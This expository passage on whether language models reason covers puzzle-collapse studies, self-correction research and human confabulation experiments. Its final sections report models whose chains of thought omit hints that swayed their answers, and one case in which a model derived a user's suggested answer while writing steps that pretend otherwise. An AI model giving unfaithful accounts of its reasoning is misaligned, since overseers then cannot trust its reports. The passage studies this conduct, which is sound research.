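The models had to write out every move, and a program checked each one. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a long chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write one. On easy puzzles, the models without a long chain of thought did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but every model's accuracy fell to almost zero on hard ones. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although most had plenty of tokens left. The researchers suggested that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

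Critics soon pointed out problems with the design. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which one of its authors says Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote, argued that the experiment couldn't separate "reasoning from typing". If a move takes about ten tokens, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks need more than 80,000, and the limit was 64,000. Some of the River Crossing puzzles were also impossible, because a boat for three can't get more than five pairs across, so failing to move six pairs wasn't a mistake.

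In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues left out towers of more than 12 disks and groups of more than five pairs. They replied that their main result still holds, because accuracy in the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at seven or eight disks, well within the output limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. An output limit might explain why a model cut its chain of thought short, but it doesn't directly explain an illegal move so early in the list.

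Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles in July 2025 and found problems with both sides' arguments. In Tower of Hanoi, their models still had trouble with about eight disks, even with help that should have reduced the problem of length. But in River Crossing, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable ones. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because more than five pairs need a boat that holds at least four people, and one pair can then ferry the others across in turn. That is easier to plan, even for a hundred pairs, than moving three pairs in a boat for two. As *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* points out, the length of a solution is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty.

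A collapse also doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of writing m correct moves in a row is 0.99ᵐ:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A graph of these chances would look like a collapse around eight disks, although the model is equally reliable on every move. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether the random choice of tokens caused the failures. DeepSeek-R1 still failed, slightly sooner, when it always chose the most probable token. This shows that random choice wasn't the cause, but a model without randomness can still get one move in a hundred wrong.

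A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, so it must have got more than 99% of its moves right. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Its reliability must have depended on the size of the puzzle, even though the rule for moving the disks is the same for every size. In River Crossing with three pairs, it typically went wrong after about four moves, though the puzzle requires only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains fewer examples of that puzzle. If so, the model's success depended partly on familiarity, as people's success in the selection task depends partly on content.

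The strongest evidence against these models comes from another version of the experiment, in which the researchers put a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same number of disks. The same happened with the checkers, so prior knowledge of the Tower of Hanoi procedure is unlikely to explain the result. So these models couldn't reliably follow a procedure through a long solution even when it was in the prompt.

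Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would want to know what caused the mistakes before saying that the models lacked the rule. One likely cause is that a model has to work out where every disk is from its own growing list of moves. Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues largely removed this difficulty by giving a small model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asking it for one move at a time. Software ran each step several times and took a vote. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. A language model can therefore apply this rule very reliably if it doesn't have to keep track of the disks itself. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided up the task, so the result doesn't show whether the model could have found the strategy.

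Shojaee and colleagues deliberately exclude such tools. They compare a model that uses them to a student who wants to take an integration exam using software that gives the answers. Excluding the tools is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a model can do alone. But the experiment had no human group, and few people could write down 255 moves without a board.

### Comparing mistakes with people's

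If models only made associations, we might expect them to make mistakes where people don't, or to repeat people's mistakes because they learned from text people wrote. Researchers have found some mistakes of each kind.

Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave language models and people the same three kinds of problem: simple inferences, syllogisms and the selection task. Like people, the models did better when the content of a problem supported the logical answer. The models' confidence was even related to people's response times. On the selection task, however, the larger models did much better than people and made different mistakes. These content effects are no more a sign of mere association in models than in Evans's students. But they can't show that models and people share a mechanism, because a model could learn the bias from text that biased people wrote.

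A more recent comparison, *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026), found that models were less influenced by content than people are. It studied two kinds of conditional. If Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50", most listeners assume that he gets nothing if he doesn't mow it. If she says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", they may well assume that the pizza is there whether he is hungry or not. In formal logic the two sentences have the same form, and neither implies anything about what happens when its condition is false.

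The researchers tested 313 people and 25 models on such sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. For the critical questions, they stated that the "if" part was false, then asked whether Paul got the money or whether there was pizza in the oven. They counted "no" as correct for the money and "yes" for the pizza. People gave the expected answer more than 88% of the time for sentences like the one about the money, but only 57% for sentences like the one about the pizza. The models did about as well as people when the context settled the answer, but much worse on the critical questions.

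Most models read every "if" the same way. Twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept closely to formal logic, and eight read every "if" as "if and only if". One of these eight, Llama 3.3 70B, gave the expected answer to 97% of the critical questions like the one about the lawn and 17% of those like the one about the pizza. Models trained to write a long chain of thought were no closer to people than the others. The language the researchers used also made little difference.

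Morosi and colleagues conclude that these models handle literal meaning accurately but don't use context as people do. The low scores are evidence of that difference rather than of bad logic, because a logician who said we can't tell whether Paul got the money would also have been wrong by the study's standard.

The result counts against the view that models only associate. A system that only reproduced the pairings in human text should understand these sentences more or less as people do. Twelve models instead treated lawns and pizza alike, as they would if they used a content-independent rule. But the question "Based on what Mary says, is it true that…?" sounds like an exercise from a logic course, and the models may have learned to answer such questions strictly. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask the same thing in the middle of an ordinary conversation, or look inside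 the models, as Kim and colleagues did with syllogisms.

### Unfamiliar problems in 2026

The models in both Apple papers are now old, and newer ones can do much more. The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its input.

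The gap between the two scores resembles the Tower of Hanoi results. A model that fails with one kind of support may succeed with another, so a low score is weak evidence that it lacks a rule. The high score is better evidence of a general ability, because a stored answer is of little use in a game whose rules the player has to discover. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the games differ from those the developers used in training. The model and its software also produced the high score together, so anyone asking whether the model reasons has to decide how much of the software to count as part of it.

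OpenAI's results in research mathematics are even harder to explain as memorised answers. The model that disproved the exponential time hypothesis can't have memorised the disproof, because nobody had published one. But a checker such as Lean filters out failed attempts, so a proof that passes doesn't show how reliably the model follows rules. A bug-free solver wouldn't make a slip like the sign error behind the three withdrawn manuscripts. In both respects, the model resembles a good mathematician more than a formal solver.

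Gottlieb and colleagues could say that the model found its proofs by association, since their test concerns how a step can be changed, not how good the results are. Association would then have to produce long arguments, including new ones, in which each statement follows from earlier ones. Buckner could accept this because he regards inference as a refined form of association. Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish the two more sharply, so they would need to explain how learned pairings alone can keep a long new proof valid throughout.

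## Self-correction in solvers, people and models

Someone who writes a long, valid proof either makes no mistakes or corrects them before finishing. Many people regard finding one's own mistakes as a mark of real reasoning. Kempt and Lavie think self-correction suggests that language models are more capable than sceptics such as Felin and Holweg allow. They count both revising intermediate results and revising an answer after a user points out a problem as self-correction. These are different abilities, and for several years models were much worse at the first.

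### Detecting, locating and repairing

Suppose a draft solution to the office puzzle reads, "Ann can't be in, because then Bob would be both in and out. So Bob is out, and Cal is in." The step about Bob is wrong, because nothing follows about him once Ann is out. To correct the draft, someone has to detect that it contains a mistake, locate it in the step about Bob, and repair it by writing that Bob could be in or out. A student may sense that a proof is wrong without finding the bad line, or find the bad line without knowing how to fix it.

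With outside feedback, the reasoner does only part of this work. A teacher who says "there's a mistake here" has already detected the error, and one who underlines the step about Bob has also located it. In unaided self-correction, which computer scientists call intrinsic self-correction, the reasoner gets no outside signal that the answer was wrong.

A formal solver detects, locates and repairs its own wrong guesses whenever it learns a clause from a conflict. But these guesses are only steps in a search, and the solver never presents them as conclusions. Learning clauses doesn't protect the solver against a wrong premise, such as a mistranslated conditional. If a bug produces a bad line in a proof certificate, a separate checker can detect and locate that line but can't repair it.

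A person can reread the draft, notice that the step about Bob has no support, and cross it out. A language model can also use its draft as input, but it can't erase anything. It can only add a correction after the mistake, such as "Wait, Bob could still be in."

### People and their own arguments

People often miss mistakes in their own arguments that they would notice in someone else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) showed this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They asked 237 people in the United States to answer five multiple-choice logic problems and explain their answers. The participants then saw each problem again, with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their own answer. For one problem, the researchers told each participant that she had chosen a different answer, and presented her real answer and argument as someone else's.

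Afterwards, 53% of the participants said they had noticed. Of the 108 others in the analysis, 60 (56%) rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right answers, so they could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent.

A second experiment, with 174 people, also measured how well participants judged their arguments while writing them. They gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The paper's discussion gives 5% for the wrong answers, which doesn't match its results.) When the researchers repeated the trick, the participants who didn't notice it rejected 69% of their own arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

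In the first experiment, the share of right answers among people who missed the trick rose from 41% to 62%, but this rise is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers had told everyone who answered wrongly that they had picked a different answer, which was in fact the right one. If everyone who missed the trick had kept the answer they thought was theirs, 59% would have been right. The difference between the 66% and the 41% is more informative, because people wouldn't produce it by keeping their supposed answer regardless of the argument.

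Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises another doubt, which is that the people included in the analysis may just not have been paying much attention. The analysis left out those who spotted the trick, and they tended to be better at the problems. Inattention might explain why the others didn't recognise their own arguments, but it doesn't explain why they rejected the bad ones more often than the good ones.

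Trouche and colleagues relate their results to Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people reason best in discussion. A speaker can start with a weak argument because listeners will point out its flaws, but listeners must avoid accepting false claims. If this is right, people partly rely on others to find their mistakes, and poor self-correction is normal in human reasoning.

### When revision made models worse

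In 2023, asking a language model to check its work usually lowered its accuracy. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again. The questions were school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA. The table gives the percentage of right answers. For the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the procedure as soon as the model was right.

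| Model | Test | First answer | After two unaided revisions | After up to two revisions of wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 2 | GSM8K | 62.0 | 36.5 | Not tested |
| Llama 2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 36.5 | Not tested |

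Earlier researchers had reported that self-correction worked, but some of them had used the correct answers in this way. The improvement doesn't even show that the models found their mistakes. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so after a wrong answer, two different guesses among the remaining four would include the right one half the time. Guessing like this after GPT-3.5's wrong first answers would raise its accuracy to 75.8 + 24.2/2 = 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved. The same method would give GPT-4 91%, which is better than its actual result.

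Without the correct answers, the models had to judge for themselves whether to change anything, and Huang and colleagues conclude that they couldn't do this properly. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it did change its answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Scores fell even when the prompts were more neutral than the request to report "any serious problems", which may have suggested that there were some. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 got worse even though they always chose the most probable token, so random choice wasn't the cause.

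If people judge other people's arguments better than their own, copies of a model might do better by criticising one another. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school arithmetic problems for two rounds. The copies got 83.0% of the answers right. A majority vote among nine independent answers, which takes the same number of responses, got 88.2%. On this test, the benefit of having several answers didn't depend on the criticism.

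The models of that period had particular trouble locating mistakes. Gladys Tyen and colleagues found that they often couldn't identify the first wrong step in a chain of thought but could often correct it once someone pointed it out. Pointing out a mistake didn't always help, though. When Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, told GPT-4o that it had made a mistake in the first line of a solution, the model could still answer that the solution was correct.

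### Training models to revise

Ye and colleagues suspected that the training text was part of the cause. People usually delete a wrong line before they publish, so the text contains few examples of a mistake followed directly by its correction. But researchers at Google DeepMind found that supplying such examples doesn't always help.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. After one version of training on examples of successful corrections, accuracy still fell from 55.4% to 41.2%. When the researchers used another set of corrections and added examples in which a right answer stays the same, the model stopped changing its results altogether. Models could also learn to correct the mistakes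 in a fixed set of examples while getting worse at correcting their own.

Their method, SCoRe, instead uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. It first trains the model to give better second answers while keeping its first answers much as they were, so that it doesn't simply learn to answer once and change nothing. It then rewards both attempts, with a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second answer is

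r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive number. If α is 2, changing a wrong answer into a right one earns 3 and keeping a right answer earns 1. Changing a right answer into a wrong one costs 2.

After this training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. The model became much better at leaving its right answers alone, spoiling about 2% of them compared with 30% before training. It still corrected only 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from about 10%. The participants in the second experiment by Trouche and colleagues distinguished less well between their right and wrong answers than the model did. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and the human figures include changes from one wrong answer to another.

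In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a model was asked for the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first wrote that 192 leaves a remainder of 1. On the second attempt, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, and correctly got 3 from 4 × 6 × 1. The model was told only that there might be an error, so it had to find the right result itself. But the example doesn't show whether it located the mistake in its division or just solved the problem again by an easier method.

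Ye and colleagues studied detecting mistakes separately from repairing them, using small networks trained from scratch on artificial school problems. The networks' most common mistake was to start calculating a quantity before knowing the numbers it depends on. The researchers trained a simple program to predict from a network's internal state whether the quantity the network had just named could be calculated yet. The program was right 99% of the time overall, and when the network had just made a mistake, the program recognised it about 60% of the time. So the network often had the information needed to detect its mistake, although it had never seen a mistake in training.

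This information was of little use unless the network could repair its mistakes. The researchers used the program to detect and delete bad sentences, then made the network try again. On one set of hard problems, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. They then trained new networks on solutions with wrong starts, each followed by a marker that means "go back". With wrong starts at about half the steps, accuracy on the same problems reached about 95%, even though the training included fewer problems in total. The networks didn't learn to add mistakes to their own solutions. When the chance of a wrong start in training was one in five, they used the marker fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

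Ye and colleagues think a network can detect some mistakes only after making them because naming a quantity focuses its attention on it. An earlier instalment of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that many mistakes are systematic, and that researchers can find some of them in the network's internal states before it writes its first step. A network may well repeat a systematic mistake when it tries again. Ye's experiment covers only one kind of mistake in small networks, but it is good evidence that detecting a mistake and repairing it are separate skills.

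DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded correction only indirectly, when a revision led to the right final answer.

### What happens after "wait"

*DeepSeek-R1* illustrates the model's growing use of "wait" with an example from the middle of training. While solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x, the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again by squaring both sides of the equation, as it had the first time. The phrase marks a new attempt, but the printed part of the solution contains no new idea. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the finished model often introduces such reconsiderations with "wait" or "alternatively".

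Language models can write self-corrections before any reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics problems to the base model that DeepSeek later trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It also wrote a stage direction for an awkward silence, presumably because it had learned such phrases from stories or online discussions. After reinforcement learning the phrases were more frequent, but answers that contained them weren't necessarily more accurate. This doesn't show that reconsidering is useless, because a model may reconsider more often on hard problems, where it is more likely to fail anyway.

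Liu and colleagues also found that chains of thought grow during training partly because of the training method itself. Its standard form divides the effect of each response by its length. If a wrong response has a value of −0.6, each token gets −0.006 in a response of 100 tokens but only −0.0006 in one of 1,000. Long wrong responses are therefore penalized less per token than short ones, so chains of thought can grow without any increase in useful checking.

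A model's words of self-correction and its actual revisions can also occur separately. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of DeepSeek's training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without exclaiming about it. Liwei Kang and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models and found that what the models wrote after first reaching an answer mostly confirmed it. Liv d'Aliberti and Manoel Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied more than a million chains of thought and found that real changes of approach were rare and seldom improved accuracy. However, making a model reconsider when it was uncertain did help.

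Some researchers have added or removed words such as "wait" to test their effect, which counting them can't show. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in which models correct a mistake in a user's message but leave the same mistake in their own text. Adding "Wait" after the mistake made many models correct it, perhaps because corrections often follow "wait" in the training text. These models evidently had some ability to make the correction but didn't use it until the word was added.

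The blind spot resembles what Trouche and colleagues found in people, but the causes may differ. The participants had committed to an answer and agreed with its conclusion. A model trained mostly on polished answers may have learned that its own side of a conversation rarely contains a correction.

In 2025 Constantin Venhoff and colleagues compared the vectors inside reasoning models during backtracking, when the text abandons one approach for another, with those in the rest of the text. Adding the difference to the models' vectors made them backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. Jake Ward and colleagues found a similar pattern inside Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been trained for reasoning. Adding this pattern to a reasoning model built from Llama caused backtracking, but adding it to Llama itself did not. Reasoning training seems to have given a new function to a pattern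 Llama already had.

These interventions show that backtracking has an internal cause that researchers can control. The researchers triggered it without adding a mistake, so a model can backtrack when nothing is wrong. To learn whether the same internal state normally responds to mistakes, they would have to vary the mistakes as well.

### Is self-correction evidence of reasoning?

Self-correction is neither necessary nor sufficient for reasoning. A thermostat that lets a room get too warm detects the difference from the set temperature and turns off the heating. It corrects the result of its own earlier action, but it doesn't reason, because it has no premises or conclusion. A person running to a meeting who glances at the office puzzle, rules out Ann and concludes that Cal is in has reasoned, even if she never checks her answer.

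Self-correction could still be evidence of reasoning if a thinker changes her conclusion because she has found a mistake that affects it, and keeps it if the mistake doesn't matter. A system that changes its answer whenever someone expresses doubt is responding to the doubt, which may have nothing to do with the argument. Melis gives a similar test for inference in general, under which a thinker gives up a conclusion when she rejects a premise it depends on.

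Researchers could test a model by planting a mistake in its draft solution to the office puzzle and asking about either Cal or Bob. The table shows how the draft's answer should change if the model corrects the mistake for the right reason.

| Planted in the draft | Question about Cal | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann is out, so Bob is out." | Stays "in" | Changes from "out" to "could be either" |
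| "Ann could be in, so Cal may be out." | Changes from "could be either" to "in" | Stays "could be either" |
| No mistake, only the word "Wait" | Stays "in" | Stays "could be either" |

A model that changes its answer whenever "wait" appears would fail the last row, and one that never revises would fail the first two. A model that simply guesses again after a hint would not reliably produce the pattern either. The test would need many puzzles with different subjects and wordings, since a model could have learned that certain sentences are usually mistakes. Researchers could also suppress the internal state that responds to the planted mistake and see whether the model still corrects it.

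The evidence so far supports only part of this pattern. Kumar and colleagues' trained model changed wrong answers much more often than right ones, so its revisions depended on something related to correctness. The results don't show whether it responded to the mistake itself or to a general sign of an unreliable answer, such as low confidence. Thompson's work on feelings of rightness suggests that people also use such signs. A person who rechecks a sum because it feels wrong may still reason well while doing so.

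Passing the test would be stronger evidence of reasoning on some definitions than on others. Pettit excluded his robot because it couldn't ask whether two propositions were consistent and use the answer to guide what it believed. A model that finds a conflict between two lines of its draft and changes its conclusion because of it does something very similar to what the robot couldn't do. Boghossian could reply that the model must also take the conflict to be a reason for the change, and no behavioural test can establish that by itself. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, the model doesn't have to take the conflict as a reason, but its revisions would have to come from a built-in rule rather than a learned association with words like "wait".

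Failing the test would be harder to interpret. A model that overlooks a planted mistake and draws the conclusion that follows from it may be reasoning correctly from a mistaken line, as people often do. But if the model leaves "Ann could be in, so Cal may be out" uncorrected and still answers that Cal must be in, its answer probably didn't come from the draft.

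## Explanations that do not match the process

A model can write a sound argument for an answer it chose for some other reason. People, too, sometimes give a sensible reason for a choice that had a different cause. Sceptics take such mismatches in language models as a sign that the models only imitate reasoning. Others reply that people would fail the same standard.

### The computation, the chain of thought and the explanation

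Suppose a model writes out steps, answers the office puzzle and then tells a user how it got the answer. We can compare the computation inside the network, the written steps (the chain of thought) and the explanation given to the user. Later forward passes can use the chain of thought to produce the answer, but the explanation comes after the answer and can't have affected it.

A network might have learned only to name the last person in the puzzle. Its chain of thought might still derive a contradiction from the assumption that Ann is in, and its explanation might be that it checked all eight arrangements. Both texts would contain valid arguments for the right answer, but neither would describe how the network reached it. Another network might rule out Ann internally, write a muddled chain of thought, and then accurately explain how it got the answer.

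An argument is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, and it can be valid without being faithful. A mathematician's published proof may be valid even though she found the theorem by drawing pictures and following false leads. An explanation can also be faithful without giving any reason to believe the answer, as when someone who guessed says "I guessed."

Claude 3.5 Haiku describes its addition as carrying the 1, but it adds along two parallel paths. Its explanation is therefore a valid way to add but not a faithful account of how the model does it. The model probably learned the explanation from texts that explain the school method, and learned to add because correct sums improved its predictions. Learning in this way did not require the explanation to match the model's own method.

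A chain of thought differs from such an explanation because it can be part of the process. If a model writes "Ann is out" and uses that line to get to Cal, the line helped produce the answer, whether or not it describes what happened inside the network. Only experiments can show whether the model used the line.

Users often see neither the chain of thought nor an explanation by the model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a well-known problem in geometry, and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that anyone could look at its chain of thought. But OpenAI had released only a summary, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another model. A reader who finds the summary humanlike may be responding partly to the experts' rewriting.

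### Stockings, faces and jam

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey that asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. When asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

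The paper also discusses a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier that is closer to reasoning. Maier asked people to find several ways to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other. When they were stuck, he walked past one cord and casually set it swinging. They then typically took less than 45 seconds to tie a weight to a cord, swing it like a pendulum and catch it while holding the other. Fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had imagined monkeys swinging from trees.

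Maier also showed some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said this hint had helped and the swinging cord had not. So even the people who correctly named the swinging cord may just have named the most plausible cause they could think of.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people usually explain their behaviour using general ideas about what causes what, rather than by observing the process that led to it. Shoppers talk about the quality of stockings, for example, because they believe that people choose stockings for their quality. On this view, people may often be right about their reasons, but they are making well-informed guesses, which are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

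Evidence from groups can't always show that a particular person was wrong about their own reasons. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. On average, related word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide." But about half the students who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, and their stated reasons may well have been the real ones.

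In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice, but three times used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

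The participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers included what they said in an interview afterwards. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces were less alike. Judges who didn't know which explanations followed a swap rated those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some explanations can't have been true of the original choice, as when a participant who had picked a blonde woman said she liked the dark hair. Others fitted only the original face, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

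A true memory and a sincere false one can sound the same. The similarity between the explanations therefore doesn't show that people make up reasons for their ordinary choices too, which Johansson and colleagues mention as a radical reading. Some participants may also have changed their minds when they saw the second photograph. Their explanation could then be true of their new preference, but would still be false of the choice they had made seconds earlier.

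The effect extends beyond faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, offered supermarket shoppers two varieties of jam or tea and secretly swapped the containers before the second taste. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall. Even with jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

The face and jam studies tested preferences rather than reasoning from premises to a conclusion, so they provide little evidence about how well people report a deduction. Trouche and colleagues' experiment is more relevant because it used a similar trick with logic problems, and many participants failed to recognise their own arguments. Together, the studies show that a healthy person can sincerely give a detailed reason that differs from her actual one.

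### What people do know about their choices

People may have better access to their reasons than the card trick suggests. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with faces but added a guided interview after some of the swaps. The interviewer laid the photograph face down and helped the participant relive in detail what she had seen and felt while choosing. With this help, participants detected the swap in 80% of cases.

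Petitmengin and colleagues infer that people can learn to observe their own decision processes. A simpler explanation is that the interview helped participants remember the face they had chosen. Someone who has just spent several minutes recalling a blonde woman will notice that the woman in the photograph has dark hair, even if they don't know why they preferred the blonde.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, which differed in nine features, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best predicted the choices.

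For the average participant, the two sets of weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 would be a perfect match. About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages fell only slightly when the researchers excluded them. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices were less accurate than the participant at working out the weights, even though they could earn money by doing so. This suggests that participants probably weren't just inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

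People knew fairly well which features had mattered to them, but they were much worse at reporting how they had combined them. Some had added up all the advantages of each option, while others had used a shortcut such as considering only the most important feature. Their reports predicted their method only weakly, with standardised coefficients of about 0.22 to 0.27.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection differently, arguing that critics confuse a decision process with its psychological causes. A shopper may correctly report that she compared the stockings and that the last pair seemed best, without knowing that its position made it seem best. The argument is fair for the shoppers but less helpful for the swapped photographs, where people cited features of a face they hadn't chosen.

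Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misreport their reasons in everyday life. Their results and Johansson's show that people sometimes do, and Morris's show that misreporting isn't typical of every kind of choice.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers have tested language models in much the same way, by adding something that influences the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the right answer to every worked example was option A, and in others the user suggested an answer. These cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 of these arguments, and only one mentioned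 the cue.

Those models didn't have the training that reasoning models get. *Reasoning for No Reason* reports that in 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models that did. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the description of a file, and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

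An explanation can leave out an influence and still describe other parts of the process accurately. The shoppers didn't mention the position of the stockings, but some of what they said about comparing them may have been true. Similarly, a model's chain of thought could describe real steps but omit the hint that changed its answer. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether the model took those steps.

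Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to a user who asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and mentioned having worked out the answer as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the answer should be 3. The researchers found that the model had in effect divided the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8, although its written steps start with the cosine and derive the answer from it. In an easier case, the square root of 0.64, they found that the model did calculate the step it wrote down.

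Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for made-up reasons without giving models any hint. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Some models tended to answer "yes" to both or "no" to both, and supported each answer with a separate argument, sometimes giving different facts about the same thing. Since random mistakes can also produce contradictions, the researchers counted them only in groups of questions where a model consistently leaned towards one answer. They found this pattern in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a long chain of thought.

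The last two models do poorly in the study with hints and well in this one. These results are compatible because a model may seldom invent an argument without a hint, yet often fail to mention a hint that it uses. Neither study's rates are a general measure of how honest chains of thought are.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of how a model works. They describe several ways in which the text can mislead, including "restoration errors", where a mistake disappears without a correction. For example, a model might write that the longest side of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 6 and 8 is 16, but then use the correct length, 10, when it adds up the sides. It would have got the 10 from somewhere other than the written step. This is evidence that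 the text is not a faithful record and that the model did a useful calculation the text leaves out.

### Training on steps that make no sense

In 2025, Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested whether a chain of thought has to make sense to be useful. They trained small networks to find routes through mazes, using examples that included steps from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising positions first. These steps follow exact rules, so a program could check every step the networks wrote.

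Networks trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid steps but still found the right route. The researchers then trained networks on examples in which the steps belonged to a different maze. These networks did about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and better in some tests, particularly on kinds of mazes that weren't in the training data.

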